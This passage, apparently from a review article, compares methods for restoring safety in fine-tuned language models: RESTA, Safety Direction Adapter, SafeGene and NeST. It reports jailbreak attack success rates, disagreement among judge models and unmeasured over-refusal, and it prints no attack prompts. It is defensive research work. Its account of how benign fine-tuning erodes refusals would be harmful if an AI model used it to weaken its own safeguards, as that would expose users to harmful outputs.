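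On the small Llama models, the patch and RESTA, a task-arithmetic method, both averaged 38.4 across the four scores. RESTA added half of a safety vector made from the original model and a weakened copy. It scored 56.7 on harmful requests and 31.6 on answering harmless ones, while the patch scored 59.3 and 27.9. RESTA lowered the knowledge score by only 0.5, so the vector apparently disturbed little else, but that score started at 7.3 and had little room to fall. SafetyLock, which reuses steering directions during generation, scored 56.6 on harmful requests but cut the score for answering harmless ones to 16.2.

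All of these differences depend on uncertain judgements. Three language models labelled the responses by majority vote, and they agreed unanimously on only 22.4% of about 276,000 items. Using a single judge instead could turn the safety gain on the small models into a loss. Han and Takahashi therefore treat the size of each improvement as a rough estimate.

### Recalibrating a trained module

Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, start with an aligned teacher and a weakened copy, the student, as task arithmetic does. But they learn the difference instead of subtracting the weights. They freeze the student, attach a LoRA to every layer and train the LoRAs to make the student behave like the teacher. The loss is

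L = L_safe + L_KL + 0.5 L_harmless.

L_safe rewards safe responses to harmful requests, and L_KL penalises next-token probabilities that differ from the teacher's on those requests. L_harmless rewards normal responses to ordinary requests, which discourages changes that would damage other behaviour. Plain subtraction has no equivalent of this term.

Wang and colleagues then discard the LoRAs in 30% of the layers. They keep those in layers whose hidden states are largest on harmful prompts relative to harmless ones, assuming that these LoRAs will affect safety most and ordinary tasks least. They built the module once for each original model, using 3,000 safety examples each time.

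Attaching the module to a fine-tuned model involves freezing the LoRAs and training a single multiplier α for each remaining layer, or about 20 numbers in a 28-layer model. The training data are 64 harmful requests and 64 examples from the customer's task. Two penalties apply to each layer's multiplier. The first, 0.1(α − 1)², pulls α towards 1, and the second, 0.01|α|, pulls it towards 0. If the training examples had no effect on a layer, the penalties alone would set α to 0.95, so recalibration stays close to the original strength by default.

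The SafeGene experiments used five chat models, each fine-tuned separately for four tasks: sorting news stories, judging sentiment, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering yes-or-no questions. The attack success rates below are averages over the tasks and three sets of harmful requests.

| Model | Original (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | With SafeGene (%) | Task accuracy before and after adding SafeGene (%) |
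|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.0 | 51.0 | 29.4 | 87.4, 87.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.7 | 42.9 | 32.5 | 90.8, 91.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 28.6 | 41.9 | 32.6 | 87.8, 87.5 |
| GLM-4 9B | 23.1 | 23.7 | 11.8 | 93.4, 94.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.7 | 40.2 | 35.8 | 91.0, 90.3 |
| Mean | 32.2 | 39.9 | 28.4 | 90.1, 90.1 |

The module more than reversed the average safety loss, but it didn't restore exactly what each model had lost. GLM-4 had lost almost no safety during fine-tuning, yet the module halved its attack success rate. With the module, Qwen3 1.7B was still 4 points less safe than the original model. The module adds roughly what it learned from the teacher, whether or not fine-tuning removed the same thing.

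Adding the safety module barely changed mean task accuracy, partly because of an odd rise in GLM-4's accuracy on news stories, from 89.8% to 95.7%. The other four models lost only 0.3 points on average. But all four tasks require only a short label, so they don't measure the quality of longer answers and are a weak test of whether the module makes a model refuse harmless requests. Wang and colleagues say over-refusal still needs checking.

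The results depend on the judge here too. The main judge was a moderation model trained on BeaverTails, which was also one of the three test sets. A second judge classified 80 of 2,400 responses from the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B as harmful, compared with 11 once the module was added and 56 for the original model. The module clearly reduced harmful responses under both judges, but the fine-tuned model's attack success rate was 42.9% under the main judge and 3.3% under the second.

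On Qwen2.5 7B, the module also did better than three earlier methods. Over two of the test sets, it lowered attack success from 47.5% to 33.8%, while SaLoRA, the best of the three, lowered it to 36.8%. SaLoRA has to be in place during fine-tuning, so it can't repair a model that someone else has already fine-tuned.

### Reusing only the location of the repair

*NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) carries over even less from the original model. It reuses the list of neurons to change but learns the changes again for each fine-tuned model. A neuron here is one entry in the wide middle layer of an MLP.

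To find the relevant neurons, they run harmful and harmless prompts through the original model and record each neuron's highest activation at any token. In each layer, a linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of prompts from these activations. Behrouzi and colleagues select the neurons with unusually large positive weights in the classifier, at least three standard deviations above the layer's average. They then group neurons that respond to similar prompts. Every neuron i in group c receives the same trainable change u_c to its incoming weights wᵢ:

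w′ᵢ = wᵢ + u_c.

All other weights stay frozen. Because neurons share their changes, training adjusts only about 0.4 million numbers on average, compared with 7.6 billion for full fine-tuning. The training set for the original models had 20,000 examples, half harmful requests paired with refusals and half ordinary questions paired with helpful answers. After training, Behrouzi and colleagues merge the changes into the weights, so the repaired model runs at its normal speed.

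They applied this to ten public models that other developers had fine-tuned for purposes such as medical consultation, financial reasoning, Russian and programming. On 1,000 jailbreak prompts, average attack success had risen from 44.5% in the original models to 53.8% after fine-tuning. The repair reduced the average to 0.8%, and no model exceeded 1.6%. The effect of fine-tuning had varied much more between models. Attack success rose from 25.7% to 58.0% in a Phi-4-mini model trained for Chinese and science, but fell from 40.5% to 32.1% in a Russian version of Llama 3.2 1B.

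These are the lowest attack success rates of the three methods, but the comparison isn't fair to the others, because NeST uses far more than 20 adjustable numbers to train new safety behaviour into each model. Its training data and the test prompts both came from WildJailbreak, though training used only plainly worded harmful requests. Results on the original models suggest that the effect isn't limited to that source. NeST cut their average attack success from 44.5% to 1.1% on WildJailbreak and from 38.7% to 1.5% on a separate jailbreak collection. With a different judge, the WildJailbreak reduction was from 17.0% to 3.9%.

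The effect on other abilities is less certain. In the original models, average accuracy fell from 60.9% to 57.2% on the knowledge test MMLU, from 74.0% to 69.1% on the science questions of ARC and from 61.2% to 60.3% on arithmetic. The models refused only 0.9% of 500 ordinary reasoning questions, but such questions rarely look suspicious enough to trigger a refusal. None of these figures comes from the ten repaired models, so a developer can't tell from them whether the medical model still gives good medical answers, a skill the repair was supposed to preserve.

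It is also unclear how much the reused neurons contribute. When Behrouzi and colleagues repeated the selection on the original model with different random seeds, an average of 76.8% of the neurons selected in either run appeared in both. With a different set of harmful prompts, the overlap was 90.2%. The selection is therefore fairly stable in the original model, but these tests did not cover the fine-tuned one. Training randomly chosen neurons, or neurons newly selected in the fine-tuned model, would show whether the original list has any special value there.

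### What "reusable" means in each case

| Method | Carried over unchanged | Fitted to each fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| RESTA | The whole safety vector and its strength | Nothing |
| Safety Direction Adapter | The whole patch and its strength | Nothing |
| SafeGene | The LoRAs and the choice of layers | One multiplier per layer |
| NeST | The list of neurons and their groups | All the changes to the weights |

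By this measure, Safety Direction Adapter and RESTA are reusable in the ordinary sense, while NeST is closer to a procedure for lightweight retraining. SafeGene is closer to the first two than its recalibration step suggests. On Qwen2.5 7B, attack success on BeaverTails was 49.6% after fine-tuning. The module lowered this to 36.0% with every multiplier fixed at 1, and recalibration lowered it to 34.6%, so the unchanged module provided about 91% of the improvement. Recalibration also raised average task accuracy from 90.4% to 91.0%, compared with 90.8% for the fine-tuned model without the module.

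None of these modules can be transferred between architectures. A safety vector needs matching weights, the LoRAs and patches need matrices of the right shape, and a list of neuron numbers is useless for a model whose neurons are ordered differently. Han and Takahashi had to extract separate patches even for Llama models of different sizes. A small expert and anti-expert can work across architectures because they need only a shared vocabulary.

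It is not yet known whether a repair survives another round of fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues designed their module for models that customers update repeatedly, but they tested it on four separate fine-tuned versions of each model, not on one model that went through several rounds. They intend users to detach the module before fine-tuning, then reattach and recalibrate it. Detaching keeps the module's file intact, but the model drifts further from the original with every round. Results from other reused modules are only partly reassuring. HeadEdit kept about half its average benefit after one round of preference tuning, and most of the Constitutional Adapters came from a slightly earlier checkpoint than the one that used them.

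Benign fine-tuning weakened the original model's safety training even though ordinary task data may contain nothing that opposes it, so a repair left in place during the next round of fine-tuning could weaken in the same way. Repairs merged into the weights, such as those of Behrouzi and colleagues, have no separate file to reattach. Glass and colleagues also found that behaviour can change even when an edit in the weights remains almost intact.

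### Reusing a module or fitting a new one

Reusing a module saves the most when building it takes a lot of data or computation. Wang and colleagues needed 3,000 safety examples to build one and 128 more for each fine-tuned model. For models fine-tuned on four tasks, that comes to about 3,500 examples, compared with 12,000 for building a new module each time. In Behrouzi and colleagues' method, reuse avoids only the search for neurons, which doesn't involve training the language model. The training, which takes more computation, still has to be repeated every time.

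Reusing a Safety Direction Adapter saves little time because a new one is quick to build. A better reason to reuse it is that the original model may separate harmful from harmless prompts more reliably than one damaged by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can change that separation a great deal. Among the small Llama models, the cosine similarity between the original refusal direction and the fine-tuned model's own ranged from 0.18 to 1.00. A direction extracted from the fine-tuned model would fit its hidden states, but it might also reflect the damage. Surprisingly, the similarity didn't predict how well the original adapter worked. One model whose direction had moved far from the original gained 6.5 points on the average of the four scores, while another with an almost unchanged direction gained 0.1.

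Adjusting the patch to each model could be a compromise. Han and Takahashi kept the patch's strength and layers fixed so that one file could serve a whole family of models, but they expect that choosing either one separately for each model would improve some results.

Developers still need to test each repaired model, whichever choice they make. Han and Takahashi advise measuring at least safety, with and without the patch, before a high-risk release, because neither the similarity of the directions nor the safety notes on a model's page reliably predicted which models would benefit. To score each model, they generated responses to roughly 5,000 prompts and had three judges label each response. This takes far more computation than extracting new directions, which takes only a minute or two, so for this method, a developer who tests every model properly saves very little computation by reusing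 the patch.
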